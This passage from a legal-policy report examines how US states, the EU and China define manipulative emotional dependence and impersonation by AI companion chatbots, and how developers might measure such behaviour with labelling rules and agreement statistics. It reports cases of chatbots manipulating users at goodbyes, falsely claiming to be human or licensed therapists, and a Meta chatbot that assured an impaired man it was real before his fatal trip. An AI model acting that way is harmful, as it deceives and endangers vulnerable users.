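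A law that treated any of these behaviours as dependence would therefore cover six times as many conversations as showed visible harm. The researchers also chose not to define overreliance by its amount, because they would have had to decide how much emotional support from an AI is too much. Instead, they looked for use that had become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the person's autonomy. Washington's phrase "exclusive reliance" matches one of those qualities, but under "inappropriate emotional dependence" a judge would have to decide how much is too much.

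On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the annotators' median score was 0.73 for the reliance behaviours and 0.53 for compulsive return. The two people who classified the goodbye replies for De Freitas and colleagues scored between 0.91 and 1 for each app. The comparison is rough because the studies used different methods, but it suggests that readers can recognise a manipulative goodbye more consistently than an unhealthy attachment. A legislature that wants predictable enforcement therefore has good reason to regulate the chatbot's replies.

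Such a rule still misses harm that builds up gradually. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the risk lies in recurring patterns, and that a reply which is harmless once may reinforce a user's withdrawal from other people if a chatbot repeats it for months. Neither state's list has a clause on accumulation, although Washington's item on exclusive reliance could cover a long series of such replies if the company designed them to encourage that reliance.

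### Europe's harm threshold

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, makes harm part of the definition. Article 5, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort a person's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban, with the same harm threshold, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic circumstances. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

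The European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines on these bans in February 2025. They do not bind the courts. They distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects the person's autonomy. Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on its severity, cumulative effects, duration and reversibility, and on the vulnerability of the people affected. One of their examples is a game that uses AI to give children unpredictable, personalised rewards so that they play compulsively.

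Under this test the tutor's praise would be lawful, because extra algebra is not a significant harm. One curiosity hook from an AI friend would probably be lawful too, though the same hook every night might not be if it made a child lose months of sleep. Under Washington's act, a court would judge the praise without any evidence of harm. But Europe's threshold requires a company to predict harm to know whether a technique is legal, which was also the difficulty with "materially detrimental" in California. The Commission's factors and examples at least give companies some of the guidance that the Design Code lacked.

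The EU principle of legal certainty requires rules to be clear and foreseeable, but EU law has no equivalent of the American practice of striking down a vague or overbroad law on its face. A European company would usually argue about whether the ban applies to its product.

### China's rule on dependence

China regulates emotional dependence directly, for adults as well as children. Its Interim Measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, apply to services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and manner of communication to provide ongoing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the rules do not cover customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools that do not provide such interaction.

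Article 8 forbids a provider to cater excessively to users and induce emotional dependence or addiction. It also mentions damage to users' real relationships, but translations differ on how this connects to the other elements. Latham & Watkins joins the elements with "and", and the Japanese translation by City-Yuwa (2026), a Tokyo law firm, also links them. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), published in English on a Chinese government website, uses "or". A regulator would need to find harm to a relationship under the "and" reading, whereas excessive catering is enough under the "or" reading, which makes the provision resemble Washington's clause on praise without that clause's reference to design.

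Other articles are more definite. A provider may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and needs a parent's consent to offer other human-like services to a child under 14. It must remind every user to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. That rule covers all five of Jessie's manipulative replies, including the curiosity hook, because it applies whenever a user asks to leave, whichever emotion the reply exploits.

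The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), for violations that endanger life or health and cause harm, but regulators can also order a service to close. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that the two largest consumer AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, closed their customised personas when the Measures took effect. Some users lost characters they had modelled on dead relatives. The article calls sustained emotional interaction a "murky" concept and notes that providers had to interpret it themselves. Two Chinese legal scholars, Dong and Wang (2026), also argue that the Measures' core concepts need better definitions, and recommend a general definition followed by a list.

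Chinese courts cannot strike down a national regulation for vagueness, so the companies could not have obtained anything like a preliminary injunction. Their response resembles the caution that *Grayned* predicts, but the required safety assessments and pressure from regulators may have contributed as much as the unclear wording. Smaller apps kept their personas running, and ByteDance directed users of its Doubao app to Maoxiang, another of its apps, which offers conversations with AI characters.

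## Defining impersonation

Bills describe three different acts as impersonation: a chatbot passing as a human being, as a member of a licensed profession, or as a particular real person. Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, has complained of all three. Her lawsuit alleged that Character.AI's bots had presented themselves to her son as a real person and as a licensed psychotherapist. In 2025 her lawyers found bots on the service that imitated Sewell.

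Different forms of AI impersonation do different kinds of harm, so one definition cannot cover them all well. A chatbot that passes as human misleads its user about who is writing the replies. One that passes as a therapist misleads the user about the training behind the advice. A copy of a singer's voice uses that voice without permission, even if listeners know that a computer made it and nobody is misled.

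### Why falsity alone does not remove protection

Impersonation usually involves saying something untrue, but the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that the Constitution can protect lies. Xavier Alvarez, a new member of a water district board in California, introduced himself at a public meeting as a retired marine who had received the Medal of Honor. He had never served. The Stolen Valor Act made it a crime to claim a military decoration falsely, whatever the setting or the speaker's reason.

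Six of the nine justices voted to strike the Act down but did not agree on a single opinion. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four, observed that laws against fraud, defamation and perjury require more than a lie, such as a victim's loss or damage to a court's work. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for two, applied a milder test than strict scrutiny but similarly observed that laws against lying usually require proof of a specific harm or apply only where harm is especially likely. Congress passed a narrower Act in 2013, covering people who lie about decorations to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit.

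A ban on every false statement by a chatbot would be too broad, as the original Act was, because it would cover an innkeeper character in a game who insists he is human to a player who knows otherwise. A ban on lies that a company's product tells its customers has firmer support, because the Court has long let states forbid misleading commercial speech. A paid companion app that tells a subscriber she is talking to a real woman deceives her about what she is buying. This argument is weaker when nobody is selling anything, and weaker still when the false statement is about a politician.

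### Passing as a human

California's 2018 bot law, SB 1001, was an early attempt to define impersonation. It forbids anyone to use a bot online "with the intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity" if the purpose is to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to sell something or influence a vote. An enforcer must prove each of these elements. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

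Like the 2013 Stolen Valor Act, the bot law requires both a lie and an attempt to gain from it. These requirements make the law fairly easy to defend in court, but also narrow. If an AI companion told a user that it was a nurse in Ohio, the law would not apply unless the companion's maker used the deception to sell the user something or to influence their vote.

According to the text on LegiScan, SB 243 requires an operator to give a "clear and conspicuous" notice if a reasonable person talking to the companion chatbot "would be misled" into believing that it is human, regardless of the operator's intent. The Future of Privacy Forum calls this a perception-based trigger and finds the same approach in Oregon's law.

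Judges are familiar with reasonable-person tests, but such a test is awkward to apply to a product named AI Friend. The maker can argue that everyone who downloads the app knows what it is. If the bot claims to be human three weeks later, it may fool a confused or lonely user but not a reasonable one. The result of the test may also change as voices become more lifelike and the public grows more used to AI. An operator can avoid the question by always showing the notice, so the uncertainty does it little harm.

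The laws also differ on timing. SB 243 does not specify when an adult must see the notice. Operators must notify known minors whether or not anything would mislead them, and remind them at least every three hours in "continuing" conversations. The Forum notes that it is unclear whether a bathroom break interrupts a continuing conversation. Washington's requirement depends only on timing, so companies do not need to predict what anyone will believe. Operators there must disclose at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours, or every hour for minors.

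A notice that a chatbot is AI may not be enough if the chatbot then claims to be real. In August 2025, Reuters reported on the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man from New Jersey. His conversation with a Meta chatbot called Big sis Billie opened with a notice that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot repeatedly assured him that it was real and invited him to an address in New York. He fell on his way to the train and died. SB 243 requires such a notice but does not forbid the chatbot to contradict it.

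Washington's law requires reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from claiming to be human. "I am a real person" and "I'm not an AI" are clearly such claims. It is less clear whether "I grew up in Ohio" counts, since it does not mention being human but could be true only of a human. A cautious operator would treat it as a claim to be human, and a court probably should too, because otherwise a company could avoid the rule by having its chatbot describe a human childhood.

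Tennessee's SB 1493, as introduced, used the much wider phrase "simulate a human being". It does not require a lie, a misled user or any gain. A language model imitates human writing by its nature, and a satnav that reads directions in a woman's voice simulates a human voice. Medical schools use simulated patients to teach students how to break bad news, and the phrase would have covered AI versions of these patients.

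The table applies the four kinds of wording to four cases. The parody is Totally Human Gary, a companion app's character who insists that he is a man and eats batteries for breakfast. In the role-play, a user asks a general assistant to play a detective, who says in the story that he is only human. The synthetic voice belongs to an AI friend that pauses and breathes like a person but makes no claim about itself. The last case is Maya, the retailer's support agent.

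| Case | California's 2018 bot law | SB 243 and Oregon: reasonable person misled | Washington: claims to be human | "Simulate a human being" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parody | Not covered | No notice needed, because the joke is obvious | Covered on a literal reading | Covered |
| Role-play the user asked for | Not covered | No notice needed, because the user set up the story | Covered on a literal reading, if the assistant is a companion | Covered |
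| Synthetic voice | Covered only if the maker uses it to deceive people into a purchase or vote | Notice needed if the voice would fool a reasonable person | Not covered by the ban on claims | Covered |
| Support agent called Maya | Covered only if the retailer uses the disguise to deceive customers into buying | Exempt while limited to customer service | A name is not a claim, and Maya is probably exempt | Covered |

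Washington's wording gives the wrong result for the parody and the role-play if a court reads it literally. A judge could avoid this by reading "claim" in its ordinary sense, since an actor playing Hamlet does not claim to be a Danish prince. The duty is also only to take reasonable measures, and a court might not consider it reasonable to stop a detective character from calling himself human.

Maya's name is harmless in itself. But if the bereaved customer asks whether Maya is a real person and the chatbot says yes, none of the four laws clearly forbids the lie. The 2018 law would apply only if the deception concerned a sale, and the companion laws largely exempt customer service. State laws against deceptive business practices might apply, but only if the lie mattered to the customer's decisions.

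Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, amended in 2025, requires a business to disclose that it is using generative AI when a customer clearly asks whether they are talking to a human. Because the customer's question triggers the duty, the business does not have to guess what a reasonable person would believe, but the rule does not protect customers who do not ask.

### Passing as a licensed professional

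Licensing laws restrict both the use of professional titles and the work itself. Someone who falsely introduces himself as a psychiatrist at a party has claimed a title, but someone who treats patients for depression has done licensed work even if he admits that he has no licence. The therapy laws in Illinois and Nevada mainly restrict the work, while California's AB 489 and Tennessee's SB 1580 restrict claims of professional status.

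California already prohibited unlicensed people from using terms, letters or phrases that suggest they are health professionals. AB 489, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies those rules to companies that develop or deploy AI. It also prohibits any term in an AI system's advertising or "functionality" that indicates or implies that a licensed human is providing its care or advice. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, and the boards that license the professions enforce the law.

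The word "functionality" covers what the chatbot writes as well as what its maker advertises. If a companion chatbot tells a woman with panic attacks that it is a licensed psychologist, an enforcer can prove the violation from that sentence. The word "implies" is less exact. "Dr Maya" on a pharmacy's website probably implies a licence, but a calm bedside manner shouldn't, because the law covers terms and phrases. For the same reason, an avatar in a white coat may not be covered.

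Tennessee's governor signed SB 1580 on 1 April 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. According to LexBlog, it forbids anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from advertising or representing to the public that the system "is or is able to act as a qualified mental health professional". The penalty is up to $5,000 per violation, and individuals can sue. The Act does not define that term, but the part of the state code it amends does, listing psychiatrists, psychologists, licensed clinical social workers, family therapists, psychiatric nurses and several others. This part of the law is clear because a company can check an advertisement against the list.

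"Able to act as" is harder to interpret. It could mean that a system has a therapist's legal standing, which no AI system has, or a therapist's skills. If it refers to skills, the Act might prohibit a company from publishing a sound clinical trial in which its chatbot treated anxiety as well as therapists did. States have much less power to ban accurate advertising than misleading advertising, so a court would have good reason to prefer the legal reading. The sponsor, Senator Page Walley, told a committee that the bill was meant to make clear that only humans can act as such professionals, which also supports that reading.

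It is also unclear whether SB 1580 covers what a chatbot writes in a private conversation. A company that instructs its chatbot to tell every user that it is a therapist arguably makes that representation to the public. If the chatbot invents the claim for one user, the company can argue that it made no representation and that one user is not the public. AB 489's reference to functionality largely avoids this problem.

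At the committee hearing, Senator Bo Watson worried that the words "develops or deploys" could make a model's developer liable separately from the company that offers it. The text limits this risk by making each party liable only for what it advertises or represents. A developer that never mentions therapy has made no such representation, even if a start-up turns its model into Dr Calm.

A title rule and a practice rule can give opposite answers about the same chatbot:

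| What the chatbot does | AB 489 and SB 1580 (the claim) | Illinois (the work) |
|---|---|---|
| Calls itself a licensed therapist and talks only about football | Forbidden in California if it implies licensed care; in Tennessee if the claim is made to the public | Probably allowed, because there is no therapy |
| States that it is only software, diagnoses a user's trauma and runs weekly exposure exercises | Allowed | Forbidden |
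| Calls itself a licensed therapist and treats the user | Forbidden in California; in Tennessee if the claim is made to the public | Forbidden |

The second row shows why a rule about claims cannot replace one about treatment, since a chatbot's treatment does not improve when it honestly says it has no licence. But a rule about claims is easier to define, because nobody has to decide where comfort ends and therapy begins. It also restricts less, because the chatbot may still discuss trauma if it does not claim to be a professional.

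Parody is easy to handle under AB 489. A comic Dr Leech who prescribes leeches for everything does not imply licensed care, as long as the joke is obvious. Role-play is harder. If a user asks the assistant to play a psychiatrist in a murder mystery, the title is part of a story and nobody is seeking treatment. If the user writes "Be my therapist" and then describes her own panic attacks, the request began as role-play, but the advice is about her real life. A bot that answers "As a licensed psychologist" then implies that the advice comes from a qualified person. It therefore matters less whether the user asked for a character than whether she is asking for real help.

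### Passing as a particular person

Laws about copies of real people fall into two groups. Replica laws, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 and the federal NO FAKES bill, protect a person's control over their own voice and image, much as a property right would. Election laws, which California, Minnesota and Hawaii have passed, protect voters from false evidence of what a candidate said or did.

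| Law | What it covers | Must the copy fool a reasonable person? | What else an enforcer or claimant must show | Parody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | A voice or likeness that people can readily attribute to a particular person | No | That the user knew the person had not authorised it | Exempt as far as the First Amendment protects it |
| NO FAKES bill | A highly realistic computer-generated copy of an identifiable person | No | Lack of consent and, usually, knowledge | Exempt |
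| California AB 2839 | Altered audio or video of candidates, election officials or voting equipment | Yes | That it was reasonably likely to harm a candidate or public confidence | Allowed only with a label |
| Minnesota's election deepfake law | A realistic recording of something a person did not say or do | Yes | Intent to injure a candidate or influence an election | No express exemption |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Election advertisements showing something a person did not say or do | Yes | Reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing votes | Allowed only with a label |

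The ELVIS Act defines a voice as a sound that people can readily identify as a particular individual's, whether it is the real voice or a simulation. This protects singers from imitation, but the definition could also cover another person's natural voice if listeners mistake it for a star's. In 2024 Scarlett Johansson complained that a ChatGPT voice called Sky sounded like hers. OpenAI replied that Sky was another actress using her natural voice, but withdrew the voice. In such a case, the Act's knowledge requirement would give the company a defence if it had not set out to copy the star. Minnesota's law avoids the problem by covering only recordings that depend substantially on technical means, not on a human impersonator's skill.

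Most chatbot conversations fall outside all five laws because they are only text. If a user asks the assistant to argue like a sitting senator, the reply doesn't contain the senator's voice or image. Advertising is different because an app that sells conversations with a named singer uses her name for trade, which Tennessee's older law already restricted. The five laws don't affect Maya, whose name and voice belong to nobody in particular, but they would matter if the retailer had cloned the voice of a real employee called Maya without asking her.

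Parody is the hardest case for this kind of law, because a good parody has to resemble its subject. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a crude mock advertisement about a well-known preacher partly because nobody could reasonably have taken it as fact. That reasoning is weaker for a parody that uses a synthetic voice, which may sound exactly like its subject. The replica laws address this with exemptions. The election laws of California and Hawaii relied on labels, and courts in both states objected.

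### Kohls v. Bonta

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris in which an AI copy of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it a parody. Governor Gavin Newsom cited the video when he signed AB 2839 that September, although a legislator had introduced the bill months before the video appeared, as the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024) notes. Kohls sued immediately.

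Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California suspended most of AB 2839 two weeks later and struck it down on 29 August 2025 in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). He ruled that the law was content-based because it applied to content about candidates, officials and voting. He also ruled that it discriminated by viewpoint, because it banned false videos that harmed a candidate but not ones that flattered the candidate.

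California argued that AB 2839 resembled established bans on fraud and defamation. Mendez answered that fraud requires someone to rely on the lie or suffer an injury, and that after *Alvarez* intent to deceive was not enough. The law required only that harm be "reasonably likely". It also let anyone who received a video sue over it, whereas defamation law limits claims to the person defamed. EPIC, which supported the state, compared the law to bans on impersonating officials but conceded that it "sweeps more broadly".

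Judge Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections. Its evidence included robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary that imitated President Biden and urged people not to vote. But he found that the law was not the least restrictive way to serve that interest. He suggested three narrower versions, which would target false speech that actually causes voter interference or intimidation, target false statements about the time and place of voting, or let only injured candidates sue.

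The vagueness ruling concerned the law's wording on harm rather than its wording on imitation. Mendez held that a speaker could not tell whether content was "reasonably likely to harm the reputation or electoral prospects of a candidate", because the same video might please some voters and anger others. When he asked the state's lawyer at the hearing whether the law covered the Harris video, the lawyer took no position. This weakened the state's case, because the governor had cited the video as the reason for the law.

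California also relied on its exception for labelled parody. The label had to be so large that it could fill the screen, and Mendez wrote that it "would kill the joke". A chatbot notice is easier to defend because it is short, states a plain fact about the seller's own product, and does not usually interrupt satire. An hourly reminder in the middle of an interactive novel would come closer to the parody label that failed.

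The injunction protects only the people and companies that sued. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that, in a separate ruling the same month, Mendez struck down a companion law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove election deepfakes flagged by users. That ruling rested on Section 230. California appealed to the Ninth Circuit in September 2025. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page kept by Kohls's lawyers, describes an answering brief that defends the ruling on AB 2655, so it is unclear whether the state is also contesting the AB 2839 decision. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled.

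### Hawaii and Montana

Hawaii tried to avoid some of these faults by requiring a culpable state of mind (scienter). Its Act 191 applied only to people who distributed deceptive election media "in reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate or changing votes. On 30 January 2026, a federal judge held the Act overbroad and vague in *The Babylon Bee, LLC v. Lopez* and permanently blocked it.

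The mental state requirement did not help because the risk was undefined. A speaker still had to estimate how voters would react, and an official would judge that estimate afterwards. California's Design Code had the same weakness. The judge also criticised the Act's breadth. It covered media made with "digital technology", an undefined term that could include any small edit to a photograph. The state's lawyer conceded that the Act applied even to a private message with one recipient.

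Montana's law prohibited AI content meant to deceive voters in the 60 days before an election, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). A political committee sent mailers with AI images of three candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun buttons. In August 2026, the state's election regulator concluded that the mailers were satire and said he would dismiss the complaints, according to the committee's lawyers in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026). Judge Susan Watters still ruled for the committee, according to Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*, so the requirement of intent to deceive did not save the law.

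### Why Minnesota's law is still in force

Minnesota's 2023 law has survived so far, but no court has upheld it on the merits. It covers a recording so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it, if the person who shares it intends to injure a candidate or influence an election. The restriction applies in the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and once voting has begun.

Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. The trial judge, Laura Provinzino, refused a preliminary injunction in January 2025. She held that Kohls lacked standing because his videos carried parody labels, so a reasonable person would not take them as real. Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed to ask for an injunction. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, agreed in February 2026 that this delay undercut her claim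 of urgency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

Two federal judges applied similar legal wording to Kohls and disagreed. Judge Provinzino thought that reasonable people would not be fooled by his labelled parodies, while Judge Mendez found that ordinary people had mistaken satirical videos for real ones. Part of the difference is that a video can lose its label when other people repost it, but the disagreement still shows that a satirist cannot easily predict how the reasonable-person test will apply.

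X Corp., Elon Musk's social media company, sued Minnesota separately in 2025, arguing that the law was vague and overbroad and interfered with its editorial choices (AI for Lawyers, *X Corp. Takes On Minnesota*). Judge Provinzino put the constitutional claims on hold until the Eighth Circuit had decided Kohls's appeal (internetcases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025). In December 2025 she ruled that X lacked standing for its Section 230 claim because it had not shown that it ever shared deepfakes with intent to influence an election (MediaPost, *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*). X has since amended its complaint, and the attorney general has asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that X still faces no credible threat of prosecution (Law360, *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*).

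Minnesota's intent requirement protects platforms from liability and also makes it harder for them to challenge the law in court. A chatbot law that prohibited only intentional deception might be similarly hard to challenge, since a company that denies intending to deceive would struggle to show that the law threatens it.

The Franson ruling also shows that chatbot companies can weaken their case for blocking a law by waiting to sue. Minnesota's ban on nudification tools became law on 7 May 2026, and xAI sued on 27 July, 81 days later and five days before the ban took effect. The judge said the delay "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026).

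### Why a claim to be human is the easiest to define

A chatbot's claim to be human is always false, and its operator always knows that. Other kinds of impersonation are harder to define. A rule against claiming to hold a licence needs a list of professions, which varies by state, and a rule against copying a real person raises questions about resemblance, consent and public debate. If a companion app writes "I'm a real person", an enforcer can find the sentence in a transcript without asking how the user felt, which was the difficulty in defining emotional support and dependence.

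Such a ban would also restrict little valuable speech if it excluded fiction. In *Alvarez*, Justice Kennedy relied on other speakers to expose a lie, and the press and public had already ridiculed Alvarez. Judge Mendez likewise pointed to fact-checking and the notes that users add to posts on X. In a private conversation with a chatbot, nobody else is present to correct it. A state could therefore defend a ban on the claim more easily than a ban on political deepfakes, although the ban would still single out a message and might have to satisfy strict scrutiny.

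The main remaining difficulty is fiction. A player who asks an AI innkeeper "Are you a man or a ghost?" is playing the game. If he writes "Seriously, is there a person typing this?", he is no longer speaking in character, and a truthful answer does little harm to the story. A rule could allow an AI to claim to be human within a story that the user has chosen, but forbid the claim in reply to a sincere question. It may sometimes be unclear whether a question is sincere, particularly when a child has been in the same role-play for months, but under *Williams* a hard question of fact does not make the standard vague.

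Customer service raises a smaller problem because some companies pass conversations between software and staff. When an employee takes over from the software, "You're talking to a person" becomes true, and the company's records will show when that happened. If the employee only approves replies that the software has drafted, it is defensible to say that the customer is talking to a person or to software. A statute could settle the point by basing the answer on who composed the message.

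## Whether a developer can test for the defined behaviour

A company that must take "reasonable measures" against a type of reply needs an automatic way to detect it before the user sees it. To build one, the company has to turn the statute's words into instructions that different people, and then a program, will apply in the same way. Washington's list of manipulative techniques includes simulated distress when a user wants to leave, which is easy to turn into such instructions, and "excessive praise", which is hard.

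### Writing a labelling rule

A developer starts with a labelling rule, a written instruction for classifying a transcript. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) breaks regulations into yes/no questions for a program that monitors AI agents. It calls for questions that a human auditor could answer from the transcript alone, such as "Does the response cite the regulation it is applying?" The question of whether a response complies with all the relevant securities regulations would first have to be divided into smaller ones.

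Washington's item on parting divides easily. Did the user say they were leaving? Did the chatbot then express distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment?

"Excessive praise" is harder to test for because the act sets no standard for it, so the tutoring company would have to supply its own. It might tell labellers to mark praise as excessive if it is about the pupil rather than the work, or if the same compliment appears more than three times in a session. People could apply that rule, but the attorney general may interpret the term differently.

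Labellers also need to know when a rule applies. Pitis and colleagues allow "not applicable" as a third answer. When three of them labelled 75 items, they often chose that answer where the intended one was "no", because nobody had told them what triggers each rule. Supplying the triggers resolved most of the disagreements. For a chatbot law, the labellers would need to know whether the user is a minor and whether the law covers the product.

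### Cohen's kappa

Several people independently label the same transcripts. The percentage of labels they agree on can be misleading, because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 1 if two labellers always agree, 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

Suppose two people each label the same 100 replies from the algebra tutor.

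| | Second labeller: excessive | Second labeller: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First labeller: excessive | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| First labeller: acceptable | 18 | 62 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 12 + 62 = 74 of the 100 replies. If they had labelled at random but at the same rates, they would both have chosen "excessive" for 20 per cent of 30 per cent of the replies, which is 6, and "acceptable" for 80 per cent of 70 per cent, which is 56, giving 62 agreements by chance. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement: (74 − 62) / (100 − 62) = 0.32. By a common convention, values above about 0.6 count as substantial agreement, so the raters fall short of that level despite agreeing on 74 per cent of the replies.

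OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable in conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI called this "fair" reliability. If the clinicians had approved about half of the replies, those percentages would correspond to kappas (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.42 to 0.54. If they had approved most of them, kappa would be lower.

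Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, can be misleadingly low when a behaviour is rare. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026), two people agreed on more than 93 per cent of items for rare labels such as "offer support", yet their kappa was close to zero. If two labellers each find a behaviour in one reply out of 50, they would agree on about 96 per cent of replies by chance, which leaves little room to do better than chance. A company testing its labelling rule for clinging goodbyes should therefore collect plenty of goodbyes instead of drawing replies at random.

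### How well people agree about emotional behaviour

Professional training does not guarantee agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health, using a shared rubric they had practised applying. Their agreement, on a statistic similar to kappa but suited to rating scales, was between 0.09 and 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers usually consider the minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a company would most want a clear answer. Interviews suggested that they disagreed because they gave different weight to immediate safety, keeping the person engaged, and the person's culture, rather than because they were careless.

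Clinicians agreed much more closely in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), which tested a structured rubric for judging how chatbots handle users at risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each of 90 conversations on five dimensions, and their agreement beyond chance was 0.77. The language model GPT-4o used the same rubric, and its agreement with their consensus was 0.81. The rubric may not explain all of the difference, because these clinicians read whole conversations while the psychiatrists rated single replies. But the result shows that experts can agree about a difficult subject when the questions are specific enough.

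The same raters can also agree more on one question than on another. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), agreement among four raters was 0.76 on how far a model had recognised a user's delusions, but only 0.35 on its emotional support, the phrase that Tennessee's original bill would have included in a criminal offence. The raters agreed more about when a model's behaviour changed than about its behaviour on any one day. This gives some support to laws aimed at patterns over time, although such patterns are harder for a filter to catch.

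New York's 2025 definition of an AI companion depends partly on whether a chatbot's questions "go beyond a direct response" to the user. The two labellers in *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure* had to make a similar distinction, between open-ended follow-up questions and questions that merely continued the topic, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.34. A company might find it hard to count such questions consistently, even if a court found the definition clear enough.

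Labellers agree more when categories are broader. In *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026), AI models labelled 40 turns of emotional support conversations. Their average agreement (kappa) was 0.63 when they chose among ten functions and 0.72 when the researchers merged those functions into three groups. A legislature could make a rule easier to apply consistently by broadening it, for example by banning all praise instead of only excessive praise, but the law would then restrict more harmless speech.

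### Rewriting a rule until its readers agree

If labellers disagree, the company can revise its rule and try again. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) automated this process, using language models in place of human readers. The study took 56 rules from the published constitution that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models and rephrased them as commands, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." The test cases were 5,000 real exchanges from WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations.

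Researchers asked five models whether each reply in a sample of 1,000 exchanges complied with each of 56 rules. For 20 of the rules, the models disagreed on more than half of the replies. For two of those rules, one about recognising universal equality and one about desiring only humanity's benefit, they disagreed on more than 85 per cent.

The researchers then wrote 12 instructions based on techniques judges use to read statutes, such as following the ordinary meaning of the words, serving the rule's purpose, or treating a list as complete. Giving all five models the same instruction usually reduced disagreement on the five rules that had divided them most, but no instruction worked for every rule. Only one of the 12 helped overall on the rule about humanity's benefit.

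Finally, the researchers revised the rules. One model judged each reply 12 times, with a different instruction each time, and the researchers measured how much its judgements varied using entropy, which is 0 if all 12 agree and 1 if they split evenly. An 11–1 split has an entropy of 0.41. Another model proposed new wordings of the rules, and the researchers kept those that lowered the entropy. The table shows the best revisions of the five rules that had divided the judgements most, measured on the 5,000 test exchanges.

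| Original rule: "Your response must ..." | Entropy | Revised rule: "Your response must ..." | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, reputation and other rights | 0.345 | not infringe them | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | not contain content that violates it | 0.051 |
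| minimise overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.033 |
| minimise long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.016 |

The change to the rule about torture shows why rewriting can help. A literal reader might say that a lemon cake recipe breaks the original rule because it does not oppose torture, while a reader who considers the rule's purpose would disagree. Both can see that the recipe doesn't promote torture.

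Most of the seven people who checked the five revisions above found no substantial change in the rules' meaning. Other attempts failed badly, and one method turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". He et al. accept that their method does not guarantee that a revised rule matches what its author intended.

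Entropy, unlike kappa, also does not correct for chance. Few ordinary conversations promote torture, so nearly every reply passes the revised rule and the readings agree almost automatically. The low score shows that the rule works for everyday conversations but is much weaker evidence about the rare ones where it matters. The readers were also language models, and all five tended towards broad readings rather than narrow ones. A company that used such a model to enforce a statute might block more than a court would, especially if the court had narrowed the law to avoid striking it down.

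### A legal definition turned into a measurement

Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, carried out the whole process with a real legal definition, that of the unauthorised practice of law. American states usually let anyone give general legal information but allow only licensed lawyers to apply the law to a particular person's situation.

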